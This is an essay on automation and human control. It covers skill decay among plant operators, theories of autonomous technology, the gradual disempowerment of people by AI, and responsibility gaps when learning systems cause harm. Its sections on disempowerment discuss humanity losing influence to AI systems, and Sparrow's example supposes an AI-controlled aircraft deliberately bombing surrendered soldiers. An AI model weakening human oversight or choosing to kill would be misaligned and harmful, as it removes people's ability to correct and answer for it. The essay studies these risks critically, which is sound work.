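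Skilled operators can move a plant to a new level of output smoothly, with few actions. Beginners overshoot and overcorrect, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge pointed out that physical skills decay without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic system may have become a beginner again. Yet he has to take over when something is wrong with the plant, which calls for unusual actions and more skill than normal. If the output starts to swing, he may not be able to tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his own actions.

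The operator's knowledge suffers too. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, which classroom teaching can't replace. An operator who takes over also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators used to come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have time to.

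Even monitoring an automated system is difficult. Studies of vigilance had found that highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Managers sometimes make operators write a log to keep them alert, but people can copy down numbers without registering their values. And if engineers installed the computer because it decides better and faster than a person, the person can't check its decisions in real time. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

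This is the best argument against Aristotle's division of knowledge. The operator is in the master's position because he may overrule the machine at any time, but he needs some of the servant's skill to judge when and how to do so, and he gets that skill by doing the servant's work. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had learned to run them by hand, and that later operators would never have those skills. A plant could therefore seem safe for a generation while fewer and fewer of its operators had them.

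The workers in one plant seem to have understood this. Managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Bainbridge thought that a skill is valuable partly because operators know they could take over if necessary. Without that knowledge, the job is boring but carries great responsibility. The writer Nicholas Carr, whose book is reviewed in *The Tools of Their Tools* in The New Atlantis, claims more broadly that automation can damage the conditions people need for meaningful work and so for meaningful lives.

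Bainbridge suggested remedies without opposing automation itself. Operators could run the plant by hand briefly in each shift or practise on simulators, though they can't rehearse a fault nobody has thought of. Where people must check a computer's decisions, it should use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even if this is less efficient. Where a failure would happen too fast for anyone to respond, the response must be automatic. If engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

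She recognised a limit to her argument. If a process can shut itself down cheaply and safely, nobody needs the skill to rescue it. A lift that stops between floors is a nuisance, but its passengers don't need to know how to haul it up. An aircraft, however, can't simply stop in flight. Loss of skill is dangerous where a person is still the last safeguard, and how much skill people lose has to be measured.

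### Servants that recognise nobody

Hegel's story concerns two self-conscious beings, so if machines aren't self-conscious, more than half of his argument doesn't apply to them. A dishwasher, for example, can neither recognise its owner nor refuse to. The owner never fought it, doesn't want its respect, and can get all the recognition he needs from his friends. The dishwasher also doesn't discover a mind of its own through its work.

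In *The Master/iSlave Dialectic* (2016), the philosopher Nolen Gertz argued that a technological object can fill the role of the other person in Hegel's master-slave dialectic. His evidence is that soldiers name their robots, protect them and even risk their lives to save them. Juchniewicz (2024) explains in *Towards (Unilateral) Recognition of “the Technological Other”* that, for Gertz, the other only has to appear conscious for the process to begin. She accepts this as a starting point but finds it hard to sustain, because Hegel's struggle depends on the risk of death. Instead of mutual recognition, she proposes a one-way kind, in which a person gives a machine a certain regard and the machine is unaware of it.

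This may well explain the soldiers' attachment to their robots, but it doesn't help the master, who needs to receive recognition. If he takes a machine's polite phrases for respect, he is worse off than Hegel's master, whose servant was at least a person. A machine may also displace people who would have recognised him. The German philosopher Axel Honneth, on whom Juchniewicz draws, holds that people gain self-confidence from love, self-respect from equal rights, and self-esteem from others' regard for what they contribute. An old man may lose some of this recognition when a care robot replaces his nurse's daily visit, even if the robot does everything perfectly.

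In a 2010 chapter called *Robots Should Be Slaves*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued that robots should be servants that people own. She held that robots are not persons, so she was not saying that anyone should treat a person as a slave. She also argued that robots' makers and owners decide what they are for, and that treating robots as companions leads people to misplace responsibility and care, as when a soldier risks his life for a bomb-disposal robot.

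Owning a machine may be bad for the owner even if Bryson is right about what machines are, and owning one therefore does not wrong it. The operator in Bainbridge's plant knows that the plant is not a person, but he still gets out of practice.

### Harmless and harmful dependence

Aristotle said that someone with no need of other people must be either a beast or a god. Literate people rely on writing to remember things, and a woman with diabetes may die without insulin that she could never make herself. She is freer with insulin than without it, because it lets her do nearly everything else she wants and does not affect her judgment.

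John Danaher, a philosopher of law and technology, thinks that dependence on machines could enrich people's lives. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that paid work is bad for most of the people who do it, and that they should welcome machines that free them for pursuits of their own, including games. Like Aristotle, he hopes for a life free from labour, but with machines doing the work instead of slaves. His argument also suggests a reply to Hegel, because people can meet resistance outside a job. A pianist struggles with a difficult piece as a ploughman struggles with a field, and she can hear her own progress.

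But Danaher also fears that people will become passive. He distinguishes moral agents, who act and answer for what they do, from moral patients, who receive benefits and harms. People surrounded by capable machines might go on receiving benefits while doing less and less, even though they would have time for activities like playing the piano.

Dependence on a service is harmful if it erodes the abilities people need to notice when the service goes wrong and respond in time. Relying on insulin does not make the woman with diabetes any worse at measuring her blood sugar or going to another pharmacy if one runs out. Bainbridge's operator has a harmful dependence, because over the years in which the machine works well, he loses the ability to deal with its failure.

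The answer depends on the circumstances as well as the machine. Someone who has forgotten how to read a map because her phone gives directions can ask a passer-by if the phone dies in a city, but she may be in serious trouble if it dies on a mountain in fog. The physician with the ranked list of patients could rank some of them herself before looking at the computer's order, which would keep her in practice and show her where she and the computer disagree.

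As with the physician and her colleagues, users need not have the abilities themselves. Airline passengers cannot fly a plane, and this does them no harm as long as the pilots can. But somebody must have the skill, and the people who depend on it need some way to hold that person to account. The next generation must have it too, which is easy to overlook while people who learned to do the work by hand are still doing it.

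A person could pass this test and still live the passive life that Danaher fears, if she could correct her machines whenever she liked but had nothing she wanted to do herself. So she also has reason to ask which abilities she would want to keep even if a machine were better at them, as people still sing although they own recordings of better singers. Only she can answer this, but her answer may be unreliable after years of being served, because she may have stopped wanting what she can no longer do. She would do better to take the skill up again for a while, as Bainbridge's operators would in each shift, before deciding whether to let it go.

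## Can technology escape everyone's command?

Even if Bainbridge's operators all stayed in practice, their industry could develop in a way none of them would have chosen. Every plant might have someone able to switch it off, yet nobody could change the plants' combined effect on wages, towns or politics. Several philosophers and social theorists have thought that modern technology is already like this, and that people are mistaken to look for the threat in a machine that wants to rule them.

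### Marx's factory

In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx quoted Aristotle on shuttles that weave by themselves. He added drily that the ancients had failed to see that machinery is the surest means of lengthening the working day. A machine that could shorten work may prolong it because an owner who has paid a lot for it wants to run it day and night before a better one makes it obsolete.

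In Chapter 15, Marx writes that a craftsman uses a tool, but "in the factory, the machine makes use of him", because the worker has to follow its movements instead of setting the pace himself. Marx had gone further in notes from 1857–58, now known as the "Fragment on Machines", where he pictured an automatic system in which workers are only "conscious linkages" between mechanical parts. In this system, the workers don't understand the science that makes the machines run, and they experience it as an alien power.

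Marx blamed the subjection of factory workers on how capitalists used machines, not on machines having escaped human command. Andrew Ure, an admirer of the factory system, had described the factory both as a group of workers skilfully tending machines and as a vast automaton that governs the workers. Marx replied that the first description could fit any large-scale use of machinery, while the second fits its use by capitalists. But he also thought that capitalists, though they commanded their workers, were ruled by competition that none of them controlled. A mill owner who shortened the working day out of kindness, for example, would lose business to one who didn't.

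Marx expected common ownership to solve this, and in the "Fragment" he hoped that machinery would eventually give everyone free time. The Soviet Union gives some reason for doubt. Lenin wanted Soviet industry to adopt the American engineer Frederick Taylor's methods of timing and dividing work, and people in state-owned factories still worked at the machines' pace.

### Heidegger on the will to mastery

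Marx thought people could take command of technology if the right people owned it, but the German philosopher Martin Heidegger saw the wish to take command as part of the problem. In *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), he observed that people regard technology as a means to their ends and so want to master it, a desire that grows more urgent "the more technology threatens to slip from human control".

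Heidegger uses the word enframing (*Gestell* in German) for a way of encountering the world in which everything appears as stock to order, store and use. When a power station is built on the Rhine, the river becomes a supplier of water pressure. Tourists who come to look at the river are stock too, ordered there by the holiday industry. A forester may walk the same paths as his grandfather, but he now supplies cellulose to paper mills, whether he knows it or not. Someone who sets out to master technology treats it as one more stock of means to organise, and so continues enframing without noticing.

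In a 1955 speech, Heidegger recommended that people keep using devices while staying able to let go of them. The gardener in the Daoist *Zhuangzi* goes further and refuses to use a labour-saving device at all.

Heidegger's diagnosis is so general that it hides differences that matter. In a 1949 lecture on which he based the essay, he said that mechanised agriculture was in essence the same as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers. An account that equates tractors with death camps cannot help anyone decide which technologies to refuse. A more modest version of his point about mastery is still useful. A hospital that distrusts its software for ranking patients may buy more software to monitor it. The hospital then has better control of the ranking, but its staff may think of patients even more as entries to manage.

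### Ellul and Winner

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave more concrete reasons for thinking that nobody is in charge. *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, is about what he called technique, meaning all the methods people have worked out to get the most efficient result in any field. It includes advertising, administration and athletic training as much as engineering.

Ellul called technique autonomous partly because choosing between methods becomes automatic. Once someone has shown that one method gets measurably better results, nobody really deliberates about whether to use it. Technique also creates the need for more technique, as cars require motorways, traffic control and emergency medicine. Because methods depend on one another, people can't keep the uses they like and drop the rest. People give a moral objection little weight unless it can be restated as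 a claim about results. Pope Francis's later criticism of a "technocratic paradigm" has much in common with Ellul's argument.

Ellul's argument is weakest in assuming that there is a single most efficient method. One method may be quicker, another safer and a third cheaper, and somebody has to decide which of these matters. In his foreword to the American edition, Ellul acknowledged that events could turn out differently if enough people became aware of the threat and asserted their freedom. His claim is best read as a description of what happens as long as people don't resist.

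In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner described reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". Suppose a school wants its pupils to write well and buys a program that marks essays for grammar and length. Teachers prepare pupils for the program, and parents compare the scores. After ten years the program still works perfectly, but the school has forgotten its original aim and takes "writing well" to mean writing long, correct sentences.

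Winner also described how large technical systems come to shape the demand for what they supply. The organisations that run them try to control their markets and regulators, look for missions that suit their equipment, and encourage needs they can meet. For example, a power company with too many power stations may advertise electric heating. People make these decisions, so some of what looks like autonomous technology is an organisation protecting its investment.

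### Gradual disempowerment

Marx's factory owner needed his workers, which is why they could strike. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) consider what would happen if owners and governments stopped needing people. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they could not run without people. AI could remove that need, and people could be disempowered, losing real influence over their lives or society, without any machine seizing power.

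*Gradual disempowerment*, an overview by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, acknowledges that economies and governments have produced wars and pollution, but points out that people have on the whole become more numerous, richer and longer-lived.

People have influence in the economy because firms want their labour and their custom. If AI does a job better and more cheaply, a firm that keeps its human staff loses business to competitors that use AI. People who have lost their wages spend less, so firms have less reason to make what those people want. Managers also hand over decisions to AI. In an example from 80,000 Hours, a board tries to change direction against the advice of its AI, and the share price collapses because the AI had the better strategy. The board still has the right to overrule the AI, but it will hesitate to do so again.

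Technology could begin to escape everyone's command before machines completely replace anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants. A team whose work costs less may win even if that work reflects human values less well.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Robert Wiblin in a 2025 interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." A government funded by taxes on AI companies could withstand a general strike and police the strikers with obedient machines. Duvenaud also expects people without jobs to have more time to protest, which would give governments a reason to restrict protest. He thinks competition with other countries would push whichever party won in the same direction.

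Countries that depend on minerals for their income offer a partial comparison. Monarchs or a few oligarchs often control these countries, and *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) notes that they have poor records of democratic freedom. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. A state's need for its citizens' work may be one of several things that support democracy.

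A less familiar argument concerns culture. Beliefs and customs have always needed people to hold them and pass them on, so a culture that ruined its members tended to die out with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that requires celibacy, have almost disappeared. If AI systems produced most stories, arguments and images, and passed many of them to other AI systems, ideas that were bad for people could spread without this check.

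These changes could also reinforce one another. In *Position* (2025), the conference version of their paper, Kulveit and colleagues write that economic power shapes cultural narratives and political decisions, while cultural shifts change economic and political behaviour. For example, a company that has replaced its staff might spend part of the savings on lobbying and on media that praise automation. A government that relied on the company's taxes would gladly loosen its rules, and voters persuaded by the praise would be less likely to object. People usually correct a failure in one area by using their influence in another, as low-paid workers have done by voting. They couldn't do that if they were losing influence in every area at once.

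### Would the owners stay in command?

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critique posted on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, argues that if wages disappear, income will go to whoever owns the capital, and the owners will be people, not machines. People could use AI to invest for them and could tax anything the machines earned. Most people might well lose their power, but to a small elite rather than to machines.

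The critic doubts that the elite would lose its power in turn if its machines were aligned, meaning they did what the people in charge of them intended. The few dozen people leading the main states and AI companies could ask truthful machines where events were heading and agree to change course. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

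Duvenaud replies that owning something doesn't guarantee control over it. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, yet it mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings who once held absolute power became figureheads, though not only through a gradual loss of power, since England beheaded one and drove out another. Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would fail to keep some small share of the income forever. His overall estimate is a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100, most likely through some gradual disempowerment followed by a failure of alignment.

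The critic also expects people with money to keep control of culture, because they will pay for what is good for them. This argument is less convincing. Culture shapes people's preferences as well as satisfying them, so rich people can pay for culture that harms them.

His best question is whether handing decisions to machines is bad at all, if the machines are wiser and better motivated than politicians. Sparrow would say that people would then have a master. But even someone who cares only about results faces a practical difficulty, because it isn't clear whom a government's AI should obey. A system that followed the president's wishes would make her a dictator, while one that served the ministry's established purposes might leave her and everyone else just approving its decisions.

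The critic would put off most work on the problem, since a slow change gives people time to understand it and respond. That is reasonable only if people can still respond by the time they understand the change. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes that AI agents act through legal entities called A-corps, takes a similarly relaxed view. It argues that if A-corps came to own much of the economy, governments could redistribute the wealth, and people could still vote and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the vote, even if people kept it, would still have much effect once the state no longer needed the voters.

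Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment are technologically deterministic, in that they treat technology as developing by its own logic while society merely adjusts. They include feedback that worsens disempowerment but none that slows it. He expects people to fight back, as the Luddites did by breaking textile machinery in 1811–12 and farm workers did by attacking threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers have already gone on strike for protection against AI, and many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals who may be good at organising. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to diverge, because their institutions differ.

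Jedlička is right that a smooth slide is unlikely, but resistance doesn't always succeed. He concedes that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect. The writers' strike put pressure on studios because they needed scripts. If studios could do without writers, a strike would cost them nothing, and the writers would have to rely on audiences or the law. Conflict may therefore have the most effect if it comes early.

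### Good decisions that nobody can contest

A government might use AI well and still give its citizens reason to complain. Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) applies his fear that people will become passive to politics. He took the word "algocracy" from the sociologist A. Aneesh, and it means government in which algorithms structure and limit how people can take part in decisions.

Danaher built on the philosopher David Estlund's case against rule by experts. If an expert claimed authority because he knows best, Estlund would answer, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Danaher argues that a public decision is legitimate only if the people subject to it can take some part in the process and understand it. Algorithms that learn from huge amounts of data tend to make both harder, so relying on them threatens legitimacy even if they make better decisions than officials do.

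Suppose a system decides who receives disability benefits and makes fewer mistakes than the tribunal it replaced. A woman whose claim it rejects may appeal, but she doesn't know which of thousands of details counted against her, so she doesn't know what to dispute. The system's overall accuracy wouldn't reassure her, because she wants to know whether it decided her own case correctly.

People who care only about outcomes will reject Danaher's premise. Others may object that few citizens understand tax law either, but a citizen can hire an accountant who does, and a court can make the tax office give its reasons. Danaher considered similar help for citizens facing algorithms, such as review boards and technology that improves people's own understanding, but doubted any of it would be enough. He was also reluctant to ban the systems, because that would mean giving up better decisions.

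### Bicycles, boilers and ultrasound

Other scholars think people who describe technology as escaping command get its history wrong. In a 1984 paper, the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker described how the bicycle got its shape. Athletic young men admired the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s because it was fast and daring, while women and older riders thought it dangerous. Supporters of the air-filled tyre offered it as a cure for vibration, but sporting cyclists laughed at it until it began to win races. Which bicycle was better depended on who was riding it, so there was no single best design to be selected automatically, as Ellul's theory would have it. The modern design won after these groups had argued about bicycles, bought them and raced them.

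Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher of technology, agrees with Marx and Heidegger that technology isn't neutral, because designs embody the interests of those who had a say in them. Factory owners, for example, preferred machines that needed less skill partly because unskilled workers were easier to control. But Feenberg concludes that people who had no say at first can force a change. Boilers on American steamboats exploded for decades, killing thousands, before Congress imposed effective safety rules in 1852. Owners had complained of the expense, yet engineers soon came to see safety as part of what makes something a boiler. When the French telephone company gave households Minitel terminals for looking up information in the 1980s, users turned them into a way to chat and flirt with strangers.

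These cases refute the claim that technology always follows its own course. They don't settle whether people could redirect AI, because the steamboat passengers had votes and the telephone company wanted its customers to keep using the terminals. Winner made a related criticism in 1993, when he argued that scholars like Pinch and Bijker studied the groups that helped shape a technology and neglected those that never got the chance.

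The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek objects to treating free people and technology as opposing sides. In *Moralizing Technology* (2011), he uses the example of ultrasound in pregnancy. A scan presents the fetus as a possible patient and makes the parents responsible for decisions that earlier parents never faced, such as whether to continue a pregnancy after signs of a serious disorder. Although the parents didn't ask for this responsibility, they aren't victims of it. Following Michel Foucault, Verbeek sees freedom as a way of relating to the forces that shape us, since nobody can live without such forces. On this view, it makes little sense to defend a self untouched by technology, because no such self has ever existed.

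Verbeek seems right about this, and his view fits relational accounts of autonomy, which hold that other people also help to form a free person. But his view doesn't imply that every technology is harmless. Parents can learn how a scan influences them, talk it over with a midwife and decline the next one. If people couldn't notice how a system was shaping them or do anything about it, they would be less free by Verbeek's own standard.

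### Nobody in command, or a few people?

Whether a few people control the system or nobody does may make little difference to the woman refused her benefit, but it matters a great deal for what she and others should do about it. If a few people are in command, citizens can try to restrain or replace them, but replacing people will change nothing if nobody is in command. C. S. Lewis suspected that humanity's power over nature is always some people's power over others. Anyone who profits from a system has a motive to deny this and say that competition leaves no choice.

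Workers' share of national income could fall in either situation, so a fall doesn't show which one we are in. *Resolving the automation paradox* shows that in a competitive economy the share can fall even while wages rise. The owners' wealth isn't decisive either, since someone can collect an income from a business she doesn't know how to run.

We learn more from what happens when people at the top give something up to try to change course. Suppose the head of an AI company stops selling a product that she thinks is doing harm. If the change lasts, she was in command of at least that much. If investors replace her and her successor brings the product back, she wasn't, but that shows only that she couldn't do it alone. The critic on the Alignment Forum thinks that a small group of leaders could succeed together, so a serious joint attempt would be a better test. If the leaders agreed to stop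 and the product disappeared, that would show that a few people could have commanded the system all along. If they kept their agreement and still failed, perhaps because new firms took over the market, Kulveit and colleagues' view would be much more plausible. Until someone tries, the evidence fits both views.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that delegation doesn't by itself disempower people permanently, because they may keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Winner had suggested a smaller test of whether they do, which doesn't require waiting for leaders to act. He proposed that people deliberately disconnect parts of a technical system for a while to learn what has come to depend on it, and he called this a kind of Luddism that aims at knowledge.

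A benefits office could test who commands its software by working without it for a month. If the staff could still process claims, the office would still be in command. If only the supplier could get claims moving again, and could name its price, the supplier would be in command. If the supplier's engineers could not say how to decide claims without the system, or how to make it decide them differently, the office would have found a small case of a technology that nobody commands.

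## Who is responsible when a machine decides?

If nobody controls a technology, there may be nobody to blame when it does harm. The same problem can arise within one hospital, even when everyone involved can be identified. Suppose the physician in the intensive-care unit has three free beds, and the computer ranks a man with pneumonia fourth. She accepts the ranking and he dies. The hospital later discovers that the software, which keeps learning from the unit's records, had begun to rank patients from his rural clinic lower because several of them had recently arrived too late to save. He had arrived early enough to be treated. Nobody had instructed the software to lower these patients' rankings or knew that it was doing so.

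### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias of the University of Kassel named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He considered it unjust to hold anyone responsible who lacks control or knowledge, the two usual conditions of responsibility.

With an ordinary machine, the maker passes control to the user through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. A candle's manual is unwritten, but everyone knows how candles behave, so a man who burns down his house while using one in the normal way is responsible. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible. Sometimes neither maker nor user is at fault. When a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole during a sandstorm, with signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, people treat the loss as an accident and share the cost.

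Learning machines upset this arrangement because they change their own rules during use. Matthias imagined lifts in an office tower that adapt to its traffic and leave an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts had altered their settings after installation. The delay is also not a defect in the usual sense, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, and engineers could not remove them all without stopping it from adapting.

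Matthias added that people often cannot supervise such machines, because the machines may have more information than their supervisors or work too fast for them. He thought society would not give the machines up, because simpler programs cannot do the same work. He concluded that the machines would cause more and more harms for which we cannot justly hold anyone responsible.

The weak step in the argument is inferring that nobody is responsible for an error because nobody could foresee it. A woman who lets a large, untrained dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but we blame her because she knew the kind of risk she was taking. Although the hospital's managers could not have known about the rural clinic, they could have known that software trained on past patients sometimes learns something false, and they could have had someone check. Matthias allowed that a manufacturer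 might be responsible for failing to warn buyers of a danger, but he set this aside as a different point. If we take that point seriously, a gap in responsibility remains only where people took every reasonable precaution and the harm happened anyway.

He also dismissed the idea of having a human expert verify each result. One of his examples was a program that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas, where people need the machine because there is no expert. The physician on the ward is an expert, but she can verify very little of the ranking because it depends on thousands of records she has never seen.

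### A robot that commits a war crime

Sparrow had applied a similar argument to weapons long before he wrote about friendly superintelligence. In *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007), he imagines an aircraft controlled by AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because guarding them would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial. Blaming the programmers may be unfair because they may have warned the army about the risk, and in any case they no longer control a machine that learns and makes its own choices, just as parents don't control their grown-up children. The commanding officer took a risk by sending the aircraft, as she would by firing artillery, but the more the aircraft itself chooses its targets, the less fair it is to blame her for them. Blaming the machine would make sense only if people could punish it, and they could do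 that only if it could suffer.

Sparrow adds the premise that an army may fight justly only if someone can answer for the deaths it causes. He thinks we owe this even to our enemies, because otherwise we treat them like vermin. On this view, it is wrong to use a weapon that typically causes deaths for which nobody can answer. Requiring a person to approve every attack would help for a while, but he expects combat to become too fast for that. Even under such a rule, a pilot who approves targets that an AI system has labelled hostile relies on the system's judgment, much as the physician relies on the ranking.

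Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but not mature enough to bear the blame. But in 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children and using them in combat, without needing to show that he controlled each child's shots. A commander could likewise be guilty of sending out a weapon she knew might attack prisoners. Sparrow might answer that this makes her responsible for taking a risk but not for the prisoners' deaths.

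His argument also depends on how autonomous the machine is, as IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points out. A strongly autonomous robot can act for its own reasons, informed by its own experience. The hospital's software doesn't, so the comparison with grown-up children doesn't apply to it. Any responsibility gap on the ward exists because nobody could predict the ranking, not because the software made its own choice.

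### Someone to blame

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher separates the question of who should pay for a harm from the question of who deserves punishment. He argues that payment is the easier problem, because legislators can make companies pay whether or not they were at fault, or set up an insurance fund. But psychological experiments suggest that people also want wrongdoers to suffer in proportion to their blame, even when they say they favour deterrence. As robots cause more harm, people will look for someone who deserves punishment, but often neither the robot nor its makers will deserve it. Danaher calls this mismatch the retribution gap.

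A strict believer in retribution might see no gap here, since no guilty person has escaped punishment. Danaher accepts this but worries about what people will do when they cannot find anyone to punish. They may turn on someone innocent or lose respect for the courts. Manufacturers might also make their robots look more human so that people blame the robots. He sees one possible benefit, since people might be more willing to listen to reformers who want less retribution in criminal justice.

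The widow might receive a large payment from the hospital's insurers and still want someone to lose their job, and the physician's name is probably the only one she knows.

### Four gaps on one ward

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias and Sparrow were concerned with only one form of responsibility, culpability. They add moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, each of which AI can undermine in a different way.

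Culpability means deserving blame for a wrong because of what one intended, knew or controlled. Neither the physician nor the engineers knew about the software's mistake. The managers who bought the software, the agency that approved it and the clerks who recorded the transfers each contributed a little. By 1980, scholars were calling this "the problem of many hands" in writing about officials in large bureaucracies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that AI makes the problem worse but did not create it.

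Moral accountability is the duty to explain one's reasons and actions to other people. When the widow asks why her husband didn't get a bed, the physician can tell her that the computer ranked him fourth, but not why. The widow may only want an explanation, and the physician couldn't have given her one even if the ranking had been correct.

Public accountability requires politicians, officials and public bodies to justify their conduct to a forum that can question them and impose consequences. If the hospital is public, citizens may ask how it rations intensive care. Doctors used to decide this case by case, and an inquiry could call them to give evidence. Programmers and data analysts now decide much of this in advance, often at a private company that keeps its methods secret.

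Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals, so it applies before anything goes wrong. The company may assume that doctors will notice strange rankings, while the doctors assume that the company tests for them, so nobody realises that the duty is theirs. Or the physician may know that she should question strange rankings but seldom do it, because the ward is busy and the hospital makes her fill in a form whenever she departs from a ranking.

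Neither better software nor better law would be enough. Software that explained its rankings would help the physician talk to the widow, but it would not have saved the man if the explanation took a specialist two weeks to interpret, or if nobody thought it was their job to read it. Insurance would pay the widow without making anyone more careful, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that a rich company can easily afford compensation.

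### Doubts about the gap

Thomas Simpson, the critic of republican freedom, and the philosopher Vincent Müller reply that bridges and buildings sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame. People accept this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci report that Simpson and Müller would permit autonomous machines that fail as rarely as engineers can make them, if they reduce both the total risk and the risk to each person. By this standard, the man's death might be a misfortune that nobody has to answer for.

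It is hard to decide what counts as a reasonable precaution for software, because engineers have less experience with it than builders have with bridges. Engineers who set the standard for a new technology may sincerely believe they did enough when a well-informed outsider would disagree. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that courts have faced this problem with doctors and have become less willing to let the profession's own opinion settle whether a doctor was negligent.

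The philosopher Peter Königs thinks that people who worry about responsibility gaps have not given a good account of exactly when the gaps occur or why they would matter. If more patients survive with the software than without it, the widow receives compensation, and the company has a financial reason to correct the fault, it isn't obvious what finding a culprit would add. But this answers worries about culpability better than worries about moral accountability. The widow would still have no explanation, and people have reason to want one even when nobody has done wrong.

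Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* goes further and denies that technology creates a gap at all. He regards moral responsibility as a flexible practice that people can extend to new kinds of technology. They can ask for answers, judge what happened and correct what went wrong without needing one guilty party for all three. The hospital could question the company, retrain the software and arrange for someone to talk to the family. This would close much of the gap, so Tigard is right that technology alone doesn't make one inevitable. But retraining software is only a repair, and it would mean little to a widow who wanted justice.

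Johannes Himmelreich objects to Sparrow's claim that it would be unfair to blame the commander. He thinks that being in command can give a commander control over whether a weapon does harm, even if she doesn't choose the target. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also appeals to the military chain of command, which already distributes responsibility among people of different ranks.

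On the ward, the medical director is the equivalent of the commander, because the director told the staff to use the software and could withdraw it. This seems the right place to look for responsibility, though the widow is unlikely to look there unprompted. But the director doesn't command the company's engineers, and no single hierarchy includes both the engineers and the physician.

Superiors can also be held responsible for too much. Danaher cites the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, who was executed after the Second World War for crimes that his troops committed in the Philippines. Communications had broken down and he allegedly didn't know about the crimes, so the verdict strikes many people as unjust. The director can fairly be held responsible for adopting the software and for failing to have it checked, but it is much less clear that she can be held responsible for this man's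 place in the ranking.

### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want organisations to arrange their work so that somebody can answer for it. They call this meaningful human control, a term from the debate about autonomous weapons. They use the account that Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published in 2018, which has two conditions, tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. If the hospital's ethics committee decides that age should count for less, the order of patients should change. If a patient has refused a ventilator, that should also affect who gets the bed. The software does not have to understand these reasons, as long as somebody can act on them. The unit failed this condition when the man's clinic counted against him in the ranking, because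 nobody at the hospital considered his clinic a reason to refuse him a bed.

Tracing requires that, for each relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in its design, development or use understands what the system can and can't do. The same person must also recognise that others may rightly hold her to account for what it does, and must be able to do what this demands of her. The condition isn't met if the engineers have the knowledge but only the physician has the sense of duty. The hospital could meet it by training an intensive-care doctor in the software's weaknesses, giving her time to look for odd patterns and letting her suspend the software.

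Human approval of every decision doesn't guarantee meaningful control. The physician can reject any ranking, but the unit may still fail both conditions. A machine that nobody supervises from minute to minute, such as a self-driving car that keeps to its own lane on a road with machine-readable signs, might satisfy them.

The tracking condition does not settle which reasons are relevant, and people disagree about them. The finance director wants short stays, each family wants its own relative treated, and the ethics committee wants a fair procedure. The hospital has to choose among these aims before anyone can tell whether the software is tracking the right reasons. A careless hospital could also satisfy the tracing condition only on paper, by sending a doctor on a half-day course and naming her responsible. If something went wrong, the hospital could then blame her for a failure she could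 not have prevented.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this kind of unfairness a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who were not used to flying by hand at that height, let the aircraft stall. The pilots made mistakes, but the airline had put them in the same position as Bainbridge's plant operators.

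In March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a pedestrian after its sensing system failed. Prosecutors charged the operator in the driver's seat but not the company. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think this is too simple, because Uber had chosen to test unfinished technology on public roads and the Arizona authorities had allowed the tests to attract technology companies. The operator deserved some of the blame, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But she may have received far more than her share, because Uber had asked her to keep watching a car that usually drove itself, and Bainbridge had explained decades earlier why people do this badly.

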